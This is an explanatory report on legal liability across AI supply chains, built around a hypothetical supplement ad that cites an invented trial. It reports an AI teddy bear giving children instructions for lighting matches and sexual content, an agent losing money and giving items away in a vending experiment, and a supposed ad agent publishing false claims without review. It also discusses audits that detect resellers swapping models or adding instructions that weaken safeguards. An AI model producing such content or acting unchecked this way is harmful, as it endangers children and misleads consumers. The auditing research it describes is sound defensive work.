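In the United States, most claims an injured person can bring arise under state law, so a federal law that overrode state law could matter more than any of the liability bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

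Senators revived the idea in September 2026 as part of a bargain. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

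The best argument for overriding state AI laws is that one uniform rule would spare companies the expense of complying with fifty different ones. The risk to injured people depends on how broadly Congress defines a state AI law. If Congress overrode only statutes written for AI, Colorado's law and probably AB 316 would be displaced, but the supplement buyer could still sue everyone for negligence. However, courts sometimes read clauses that override state law to include ordinary injury claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred patients' suits under state common law. On a similar reading, the buyer could lose the negligence claim against the model developer and be left with a federal duty that only the government enforces.

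The AI LEAD Act takes the opposite approach. It sets a national minimum and lets states adopt stronger protections.

### Responsibility according to control

Ian Brown's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written in 2023 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that regulators should assign each duty along the chain to the organisations best able to carry it out. Brown doesn't think contracts alone can do this, because a small business has little power to negotiate with a large model developer, so regulators would have to require companies to share information and give outsiders enough access to check it.

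For the supplement ad, this approach would require the developer to test how often its model invents medical evidence and tell builders the results. The builder would have to add a check for health claims, and the agency would have to find the study before publishing the ad. Each duty seems reasonable, but "best able" can describe several companies at once, and a company that expects another to catch the mistake may not check carefully.

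Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) suggests allocating responsibility for generative AI by each party's level of control, as cloud computing does. Cloud companies secure the data centres, customers secure their own accounts and settings, and both know in advance which part is theirs. The framework also raises the possibility of no-fault insurance for harm that remains.

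The cloud comparison fits generated text less well. Investigators can often tell whether a breach came through the cloud company's equipment or a customer's weak password. But the invented trial came from a model that tends to make things up, an app that may have asked for proof and a brief that contained none. Although the framework doesn't require anyone to provide no-fault insurance, that insurance would help the supplement buyer more than any other part of the framework, because the buyer could receive money without proving which of these caused the false claim.

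### How far along the chain can each company see?

Cobbe, Veale and Singh explain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) why it is difficult in practice to divide duties by control. They describe an "accountability horizon", the limit beyond which a company can't see who else is in the chain or what they are doing. A company generally knows the businesses it has contracts with, but it often knows little about anyone beyond them.

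In the supplement case, the developer knows the reseller, the reseller knows the app builder, the app builder knows the agency, and the agency deals with the supplement company and the network. If the network received twenty complaints about invented trials in health ads, it would know which agencies had uploaded the ads but would have no channel to the builder whose template was responsible. The builder might go on producing the same kind of ad for years. Article 53 requires the developer to give information to the builder, and Colorado's law requires developers to give it to deployers. Neither requires companies to report harm back up the chain, which would be the easiest way to find a fault that affects many customers at once.

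*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* builds on Cobbe and colleagues' work and proposes keeping the business that uses the AI in a regulated activity as the main responsible party, while also regulating its suppliers. Microsoft, which is both a model developer and a reseller, helped to fund the research, but the proposal would increase the duties on companies like it. In advertising, the supplement company and its agency would answer first, much as under existing law. The difference is that a regulator could then also pursue the builder for its template or the developer for known faults that it had not disclosed.

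### When the system acts by itself

AI agents make all these schemes harder to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release and people in clearly separate roles. An agent can choose its own tools and change its approach as it works. The Act divides duties among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer, and agents widen the gaps in what each party knows. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure by providers is not enough to solve what they call the many-hands problem, in which so many parties contribute that responsibility becomes fragmented.

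They illustrate the behaviour with Anthropic's experiments in which its Claude model ran a small vending business. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices and gave away a games console. The losses were trivial, but no single instruction or answer caused them.

An advertising agent could produce the supplement ad in the same way. Suppose the agency told an agent to sell as many capsules as possible within a budget, and the agent tested hundreds of headlines and kept the ones that sold best. It might keep "As good as your blood pressure pills" without any person reading it. The agency would have even less of an excuse than before, since it chose to remove its own review. The builder would also be more exposed to liability, because its product would now select what to publish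 instead of only drafting it.

Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI agent to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would have machine-readable legal limits that software checks before each action, and its authority could be revoked. They argue that without such a system, businesses could not manage or insure the risk of strict liability, and that organisations should admit only registered agents.

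Registration would help the supplement buyer little, because the buyer can already identify the agency and the supplement company. It would help more in a case like Henry's Boots, where the seller disappeared. Fraudsters would not register honestly, but a network could refuse ads from agents without a verified owner. A register would show who is responsible for an agent, but not how much of the loss that person could recover from the companies that built the agent and its model.

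## How far can contracts shift responsibility?

The companies in an AI supply chain also divide responsibility among themselves by contract. Small customers usually have to accept a larger company's standard terms, which push most of the risk downstream.

### What the customer takes on

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI's policy bans any use that exploits, endangers or sexualises people under 18. The company said in 2025 that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that it monitors and enforces them, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. OpenAI's agreement with business customers also prohibits them from bypassing its safety measures.

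Many developers also require the application builder to adopt safeguards or impose rules on its own users, which lawyers call a flow-down. Anthropic requires builders to use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that a product runs on AI, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. In the supplement case, the developer, the reseller and the app builder might each have banned false health claims in their terms. The agency would have accepted the app builder's ban when it signed up for the app, but the invented trial would still have reached the public because nobody checked the ad.

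A contractual ban on a misuse is useful evidence that the developer did not encourage it. The ban can also count against the developer, since a company that prohibits false health claims must have foreseen that someone would use its model to make them.

Disclaimers have a similar limit. Standard terms warn that output may be wrong and tell customers to check it. This helps the app builder if the agency complains about the trial, but it doesn't help a company that promised the public something else. Advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz advise that regulators will compare a brand's safety claims with what its AI does. They also point out that generative AI is well known to be unpredictable, so "we didn't expect it to say that" probably won't work as a defence.

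A liability cap limits how much one company can owe another. OpenAI's business terms have traditionally set the cap at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Customers also agree to indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from their use of its services, according to *Indemnification Obligation* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms. Caps usually don't apply to indemnities.

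Suppose the app builder had bought the model directly from a developer with terms like these, for $40,000 a year, and a court awarded the person who had the stroke $3 million. If the builder had to pay, it could recover at most $40,000 from the developer. If the developer had to pay, it could demand the full $3 million from the builder.

Ad platforms use indemnities too. Google's standard advertising terms require customers to cover claims related to their ads. OpenAI now sells advertising, and its *Advertising Terms* (2026) take effect when someone uses the service. That person also promises that they have authority to bind their organisation, so an agency employee could commit a client to terms that the client never read.

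It is less clear whether a platform could use such a clause to recover the cost of its own AI's mistake. American courts commonly require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. In the supplement case, the network would argue that the headline was part of the customer's ad, and the agency would reply that it had never agreed to cover mistakes made by the network's software.

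### What the developer covers

Some developers protect customers against copyright claims. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI agrees to indemnify API customers against claims that using or distributing the output infringes a third party's intellectual property. Microsoft made a similar commitment in 2023 to customers who used its content filters and other safeguards.

OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply if the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing, or if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. ConductAtlas counts six such exceptions. Some of them depend on users' conduct, so an app builder could lose its protection without knowing it if an agency using the app switched off a filter.

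Another long-standing exception to the indemnity is for trademark claims over output used in trade, which includes nearly every advertisement. In October 2026 OpenAI added Prompt-to-Voice, a feature whose users must get a person's express consent before reproducing their voice. ConductAtlas reports that the indemnity doesn't cover this feature.

| Who sues over an AI-made ad | Does OpenAI's output indemnity protect the customer? |
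|---|---|
| A photographer whose picture the output copies | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| A rival whose trademark the output uses | Probably not |
| A singer whose voice Prompt-to-Voice reproduced | No |
| A cardiologist suing for defamation over an invented study | No |
| A buyer who had a stroke after reading a false health claim | No |

There is a reasonable argument for indemnities that cover copyright but not deception or injury. A customer can't compare an image with everything in the model's training data, but a supplement company can easily check whether it ran the trial its ad cites. The argument is much weaker for products that talk directly to the public, because nobody checks each answer before the user receives it.

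### The Kumma teddy bear

Kumma was a $99 teddy bear with a built-in chatbot, made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested it along with three other AI toys. The group's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) describes toys marketed for ages 3 to 12 that ran largely on the same technology as adult chatbots. Some of the toys had effective safeguards, but Kumma's broke down during long conversations.

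The bear explained where to find knives, pills and matches, and gave step-by-step instructions for lighting the matches. It also described sexual fetishes in detail and asked the tester, who was posing as a child, which would be the most fun to explore.

FoloToy let customers choose the model, and the answers came from two developers' models. The answers about knives, pills and matches came from a model by the French company Mistral, according to Landymore's *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids*, written for the technology site Futurism. The sexual answers came from the default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) blurred this distinction by mentioning the matches when it explained why OpenAI had acted against the toymaker.

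OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG published its findings, as Harding (2025) reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. It resumed sales after a review of about a week.

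### Which model did Kumma use next?

Reports conflict on what powered FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, after it went back on sale. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported, citing FoloToy's website, that Kumma now ran on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance. Around the same time, FoloToy's customer portal listed two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* took this as a sign that OpenAI had ended its suspension of FoloToy, but neither company confirmed it.

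In March 2026 PIRG found that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI told the group the toymaker's access was still revoked. PIRG suggested that FoloToy might be making a false claim, have opened an account under another name, or be using one of OpenAI's freely downloadable models. Even if FoloToy was using a downloadable model, the advertising would be wrong, because GPT-5.1 was not one of them.

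OpenAI's statement is the best evidence about FoloToy's own account, and a list of options in a portal doesn't prove which model answered a child. But the statement doesn't rule out that a reseller or chatbot platform passed the bear's requests to OpenAI, which might then have seen only that company's name. Without records from FoloToy or its suppliers, nobody outside those companies can tell which model answered.

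The same uncertainty surrounds a toy rabbit from the Shenzhen company Alilo, which advertised it as running on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI told Harding it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo was using its models in some other way.

### What the suspension achieved

PIRG found that Kumma behaved better in December 2025, and a year later the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer tests, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Alilo's rabbit failed for the second year in a row, giving advice on padded cuffs and safe words.

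It's hard to say how much of Kumma's improvement came from the suspension. FoloToy also faced bad publicity just before Christmas. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause in sales as "a choice" and credits new rules in the company's own cloud software, which apply whichever model is answering. Landymore thought replacing GPT-4o explained most of the improvement. If FoloToy is right, then as the toy's builder it could have prevented the harm all along.

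The episode shows that a developer can cut off a known customer within a day. OpenAI said that it monitored its customers, but it depended on outsiders to find this problem, and acted only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it. FoloToy says its toys don't rely on any single model provider by default, so losing one supplier didn't have to stop the product.

OpenAI could have learned more about developers' products by asking. When PIRG signed up for developer accounts, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. Even so, PIRG built a simulated teddy bear on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in less than 15 minutes each. Anthropic's question would have given it a list of builders to check, but a dishonest builder could have lied.

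Google's terms forbid builders from using its models in products directed at minors. PIRG still found five toys whose makers claimed to use them, and more than 20 that supposedly used OpenAI's models. Some of the advertisements misspelled the models' names, so some of these claims may be false.

Distributors had more control over AI toys than the model developers did. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. Amazon had removed most of them by December 2 and now requires brands to get approval before selling them, according to Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026). A few were still listed, and Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reported that eBay had not taken similar action. Amazon could remove a toy without knowing which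 model it used. It also acted before the law required it to, as California will soon ban sales of such toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

### Where the contracts stop working

A child who followed Kumma's instructions for lighting a match would have had no contract with OpenAI or Mistral, so neither developer could have used its liability cap or disclaimer against the child. The contracts would matter only when the companies tried to recover any compensation they had paid from each other.

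An indemnity is worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If the app builder in the $3 million example had $200,000, the developer would have to pay the remaining $2.8 million, however well the clause was drafted. Large developers know this, so they probably value the indemnity mostly as a way to make customers careful and to settle small claims.

Enforcing a usage policy can also give a developer the knowledge that secondary liability depends on. Under the standard in the FTC's Rytr order, a developer that ignores its software's warning about a customer's fake reviews is worse off than one that never checked. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to monitor less, which would be bad for the public. A better rule would treat reasonable monitoring as evidence of care and punish only the failure to act on its findings.

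A developer that advertises its monitoring takes another risk. The federal ban on deception covers what companies tell customers about their own products, so a promise to "monitor and enforce" has to be true. Meta already faces claims over similar promises in the *Calise* case, although the plaintiffs there are its own users.

### Clauses that courts will not enforce

Some laws limit what a contract can do even between the companies that signed it. California doesn't let anyone contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to a clause that only limited damages. A developer that deliberately harmed a customer therefore could not rely on a damages cap, though one that was merely careless often could. Another California statute voids an indemnity for a future act if the protected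 party knows the act is unlawful when committing it, so an agency that knowingly published a fake trial could not use an indemnity to make its client pay.

British law prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. That protects the victim, but it doesn't necessarily stop companies from agreeing which of them will pay. In *Thompson v. T Lohan* (1987), a man died in an accident involving a hired excavator and its driver. The Court of Appeal let the excavator's owner pass the cost to the firm that had hired it, because the man's widow had already received compensation.

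Colorado's new law voids some indemnities between AI companies, but only for discrimination claims. Consumers have more protection than businesses. ConductAtlas notes that consumer law in the EU, the UK and some American states may limit OpenAI's ability to enforce an indemnity against an individual.

### Insurers are withdrawing some cover

Insurance often makes a small company's indemnity worth something. An ordinary American business policy covers bodily injury and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes both kinds of cover for harm arising from generative AI, and another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.

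If the supplement company's policy contained the first exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the stroke as well as for any defamation of a cardiologist. Under the second, the insurer might still cover the stroke. The buyer could receive millions or almost nothing depending on which exclusion the policy contained, and would have no say in that choice.

Ordinary business policies generally don't cover advertising injury by companies whose business is advertising, so agencies buy professional liability insurance. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for these professional liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under it, an agency that used a model only to shorten a headline could lose its cover for the ad. AIG also sought regulators' approval for AI exclusions that year, although it said it had no immediate plans to use them.

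Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. Since 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, has offered a policy backed by Lloyd's underwriters that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such policies could lead builders to make safer products if insurers tested the products first, but the builders most likely to cause harm may not buy them.

### What an advertiser should agree with its agency

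Advertisers and agencies can often negotiate their contracts with each other. In 2023 ISBA and the IPA, the British trade bodies for advertisers and agencies, published joint principles on generative AI. Under the principles, each side should be open about its use of AI and get the other's agreement before supplying it with AI-generated material.

Disclosure alone would not have been enough for the supplement company, which could have known that a model wrote the ad without knowing that the trial was invented. The contract should also have named the person who had to find evidence for each health claim before publication, and required the agency to keep automatic rewriting off or send the company every new version for approval. An indemnity from the agency would also have been worth having, but those two steps would have prevented the stroke.

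## Can anyone prove which party and which model produced the harm?

Contracts and insurance determine who pays only after someone has shown where the false claim came from. The person who had the stroke would have at most a screenshot of the ad to start with. Their lawyers would have to trace the claim back through the network, the agency, the app, the reseller and the model, and each company holds only part of the record.

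### Who holds which record?

| What the buyer's lawyers need | Who has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's brief | Agency, app builder | Until someone deletes the project or account |
| The app's hidden instructions on that day | App builder | As long as the builder keeps old versions |
| The model's name, version and settings | App builder, reseller, developer | Varies; the builder may have recorded only a general model name |
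| The model's original answer | App builder, sometimes the reseller or developer | Usually 30 days in OpenAI's logs; varies elsewhere |
| Later edits, including the network's headline | Agency, network | Depends on each company's policy |
| The approval and the decision to publish | Agency, supplement company, network | As long as they keep emails and account records |

The original answer is the most valuable of these, because it would show whether the invented trial came from the model or from the account manager. Running the same brief through the app again is a poor substitute, because a model's output is partly random and the developer or the builder may have updated something since. If the app invented a trial in 30 out of 100 new attempts, that would be good evidence of a fault in the app but would not prove who wrote this particular sentence.

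According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Builders control how long they keep the data their own apps store. For business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, OpenAI never logs the requests or answers.

Someone recovering from a stroke could easily spend those 30 days in hospital, and American states commonly allow two years or more to sue. The developer would normally have deleted its copy by then, without anyone having done anything wrong.

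In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A letter from the buyer's lawyers would therefore help preserve evidence, but only at companies the lawyers can identify. They could identify the supplement company and the network from the ad. They would have to learn about the agency from one of those two, about the app from the agency, and about the reseller from the app builder. Each step could take months and require a subpoena.

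### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The biggest court dispute over AI logs is about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's past answers to find out how often it had reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs of its models' answers and to store them separately. The order covered consumer chats and API traffic, except for customers whose data OpenAI did not store. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users.

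The duty lasted about four and a half months. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, ended it as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue keeping the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

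The parties separately disputed access to the logs. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He rejected OpenAI's privacy objection and its offer to search for the relevant chats itself. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. She put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

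The publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked for penalties again in July. They allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs, deleted billions of consumer chats and compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. They also say OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the 20 million chats in the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals. The first version it handed over contained 19 billion redactions, and they quote Wang calling that data "unusable". A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence", according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their request on routine practices in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions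 Motion* (2026).

The allegation about API logs matters most for advertising, because ad-writing apps normally reach a model through an API. The News Plaintiffs also say that, soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched those logs for the examples of copying in the newspaper's complaint. If that is right, a developer that acts quickly enough can search for a particular passage, and the stroke victim would want the same search for the sentence about a 12-week trial. But the Times wrote to OpenAI about preserving evidence less than a month after suing, and the publishers say most of the API logs still disappeared, so an injured person with one lawyer would probably have even less success in getting logs preserved.

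When a company loses evidence, US federal rules allow a judge to order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Neither remedy applies to logs that the company deleted routinely before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. The EU's new presumptions about defective products make some of this easier to prove, but only for the kinds of harm its directive covers.

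A rule could require builders of ad-writing apps to keep the brief, the hidden instructions, the model version and the model's answer for a few years. This would give the buyer's lawyers most of what they need with little loss of privacy, because the company intends to publish the ads. Keeping every log indefinitely would be a bad solution, since many chats are private.

### When a reseller supplies a different model

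The builder's records would show which model the builder requested, but not necessarily which one produced the output. This is mainly a problem with unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models without the developer's permission, often to customers in countries that the developer doesn't serve.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited this market in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They began with 2,113 papers that had published code and were accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 92 used language models through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one unofficial service. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that called the same services, and repeated the search until it turned up nothing new. They found 17 services, which 187 research papers had used.

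Fifteen of the 17 suppliers were run by individuals who gave no transparent information about their identity. Only one had a valid corporate registration, and four had closed by the time the study was finished. A builder that bought from one of those four might have no supplier left to sue or subpoena.

The audit tested three services in depth, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each sold eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 24 combinations of service and model. For the main test, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that sends a service specially designed questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised.

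That figure includes some fairly mild mismatches. In seven of the 11 cases, the match was another model from the same company, including one service that advertised GPT-5-mini but seemed to supply the full GPT-5. The other four matched a different company's model: two services selling "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, one selling GPT-4o-mini matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and one selling a DeepSeek model matched Google's Gemma.

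The tool is fairly reliable. In a trial on six services whose real models the researchers knew, it wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 results should be a false positive, so error alone can't explain 11 mismatches. Individual matches are less certain. The two services that seemed to use GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A small model should have done far worse; Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% on the same test. The services may have switched between models, or the tool may have named the wrong one.

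The largest performance gap appeared in a model that the fingerprint test had identified correctly at all three unofficial services. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through those services, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. A builder could therefore test the real model's medical knowledge, buy access to the same model from a reseller, and put a much worse version into its app.

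Models gave more harmful answers through unofficial services than through the developer's own service in some tests, and less harmful answers in others. Under one attack meant to make a model answer harmful requests, GPT-5-mini's average harmfulness score was 0.05 through one unofficial service and 0.01 through OpenAI. Under another, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the three unofficial services. An answer from an unofficial service is therefore weak evidence of whether the developer's own model is safe.

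These results cover three services between September and December 2025, and the other 14 may be better or worse. The audit also left out authorised resellers such as AWS, but it shows how a developer could be blamed for another company's model. If the ad-writing app advertised GPT-5 but its reseller supplied GLM-4-9B, the buyer's lawyers would sue OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that it had no record of the request, but that would also be true if the record had expired or the reseller had used another customer's account. The same doubt arose over the Kumma teddy bear.

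The app builder would be in a worse position than OpenAI. It may not know which model it bought, but it sold the finished app under its own name. A court could well find that buying a model for health advertising from an anonymous seller was careless. Paying more would not have protected the builder, since the audit found no relationship between a service's price and how far its accuracy fell.

### How an identity test works

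A builder can check its reseller with a statistical test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed one that compares a service with a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer:

1. The tester picks 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the service once.
2. The genuine copy answers each prompt 100 times.
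3. The tester scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the genuine model. If a word was the model's first choice at that point, its rank is 1; if it was the fiftieth choice, its rank is 50. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks.
4. For each prompt, the tester works out where the service's answer falls among the 100 genuine ones. If 90 of them have lower scores, its percentile is 0.90. A random draw breaks any ties.
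5. The tester checks whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service uses the genuine model, its answers come from the same source as the genuine answers, so each should be equally likely to fall at any percentile among them. A different model tends to choose words to which the genuine model assigns low probability, so the percentiles of its answers cluster together.

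The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile. If the percentiles were evenly spaced, r₍ᵢ₎ would equal (2i − 1)/(2n), so the sum grows as they bunch up. The tester rejects the service if a sum this large would occur less than 5% of the time with the genuine model. An honest service therefore has roughly a 5% chance of failing.

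The test catches some changes much better than others. Zhu and colleagues averaged its detection rate over cases in which the altered model supplied anywhere from none to all of the answers. The average was about 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider secretly added instructions that undermined the model's safeguards. When Google's Gemma-2-9B was compressed to save computing power, the average was 0.39 for heavy compression and 0.05 for light compression. The test also needs a local copy of the model, so nobody outside the developer can use it on a model whose weights are private.

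### Hidden instructions cause false alarms

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system prompt can trigger false alarms, a more serious problem for anyone testing an application. The researchers left five small models unchanged and added each of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The rank-based test raised a false alarm in eight of the 15 cases (53%), including all five with the longest prompt. Model Equality Testing, an older test that compares the text of answers directly, did so in ten (67%).

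AgentProv tests whether a service is running the same model as a trusted reference by comparing their actions instead of their words. It gives each model 20 tasks, such as sending an email, and offers several equally suitable tools for each, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. It repeats each task 50 times and compares how often the service and the reference choose each tool. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets of choices together and measures how large a difference the shuffling alone produces. It detected the difference in all 630 pairs of distinct models and raised a false alarm in one of the 15 system-prompt cases. It also works for models with private weights, because the developer's official API can serve as the reference. An audit costs less than a dollar.

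Fifteen cases are too few to measure a false alarm rate precisely, and a reseller that supplied the genuine model for about half of its requests could pass the test. When Wang and colleagues applied three tests to nine models sold through OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to various providers, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two and Model Equality Testing accepted one. Nobody knew which models were genuine, so the comparison couldn't show which test was right. In court, each side could hire an expert whose preferred test supported its case.

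Whether an alarm caused by hidden instructions is false depends on the question being asked. A developer wrongly accused only because its name is on the service would call the alarm false, since the model is the same. But if a reseller secretly told the model to sound more persuasive, and the ad then cited an invented trial, the buyer would want to know about the instruction, for which the reseller would be responsible.

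In the supplement case, these findings suggest that the app builder should test its reseller's service directly. The buyer's expert could reach the model only through the app, whose instructions and templates would distort the results. An ad-writing app would also probably not let the expert offer the model a choice of email tools.

### One headline is harder than a live service

Even a perfect test would show what a service supplies only on the day of the test. Unofficial resellers can change models without notice, so Zhang and colleagues warn that passing during one period doesn't establish what a service supplies later. A test in March is also weak evidence of which model produced an ad the previous October, unless the builder has consistent results from tests that September and November.

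The tests also need many answers. If the supplement ad's text fell at the 97th percentile among the genuine model's answers to the same prompt, that would be weak evidence that a different model wrote it, because 3% of the genuine model's own answers would rank at least as high. The rank-based test is informative only when results are combined across 100 prompts, and AgentProv uses 1,000 requests, whereas a ten-word headline is a single answer.

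Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise a model from its habits of wording, without sending it any questions. Zhu and colleagues cite such work but also report that fingerprinting has failed to detect compressed versions of a model. A classifier normally chooses from a list of models it has learned to recognise, so it may pick one even if the text came from a new model or a person. In the supplement case, the app's instructions would have affected the style, the agency might have edited the text, and the network's AI rewrote the headline. A classifier's result might help investigators choose which company to look at first, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

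Such tests are less developed for images. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) leaves extending them to image generators for future work. An image that still carries a provenance mark may be easier to trace.

A civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. Billing records could help, since businesses usually keep them for years, long after the developer has deleted its logs. An invoice might show that the app builder paid for one model in October and used no other. Together with the agency's saved draft, that could be enough to link the invented trial to the app and, if the reseller was authorised, to the developer. An invoice from an anonymous reseller would prove only what the builder thought it was buying.

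## How should the loss be divided when several parties contributed?

Even if the person who had the stroke traces the invented trial to the ad-writing app, finds the agency's draft and shows that the network's AI wrote the headline, a court must still decide how much each company pays. Lawyers and economists have proposed several principles for dividing a loss, and in the supplement case different principles would benefit different companies.

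### Four principles

Courts usually start with fault, and the more careless party pays more, so the supplement company and the agency fare worst, as they do under advertising law. This approach rewards care and fits most people's sense of justice. But juries find it hard to compare different kinds of carelessness, such as an account manager's failure to ask one question and a developer's decision to cut short months of testing.

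A related principle divides the loss by what each party controlled, usually combined with what it could foresee. Blycha and colleagues treat an AI system as a stack of layers and would hold the company that controls a layer liable when that layer fails. Recording a downstream business as the system's owner would not make it responsible for layers it can't control. This protects the agency against hidden faults in the model, but like Singapore's framework it is less useful when nobody can tell which layer produced a sentence. Foresight is also divided, since the agency could foresee that a false health claim might hurt someone, and the developer could foresee that its model would invent evidence.

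Others argue that whoever profits from a risk should pay for it, but the result depends heavily on which profit the court counts. The developer might earn a fraction of a cent for writing the ad while the network earns thousands of dollars for showing it, yet the developer's total revenue could be enormous. The argument is better when based on insurance. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. That is a good reason to make a large company pay instead of an injured person, but it doesn't help a court choose between two large companies.

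The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, since that party will then prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the harm. The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the mathematics. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply Shavell's reasoning to companies that handle data and warn that those that face no liability invest too little in prevention.

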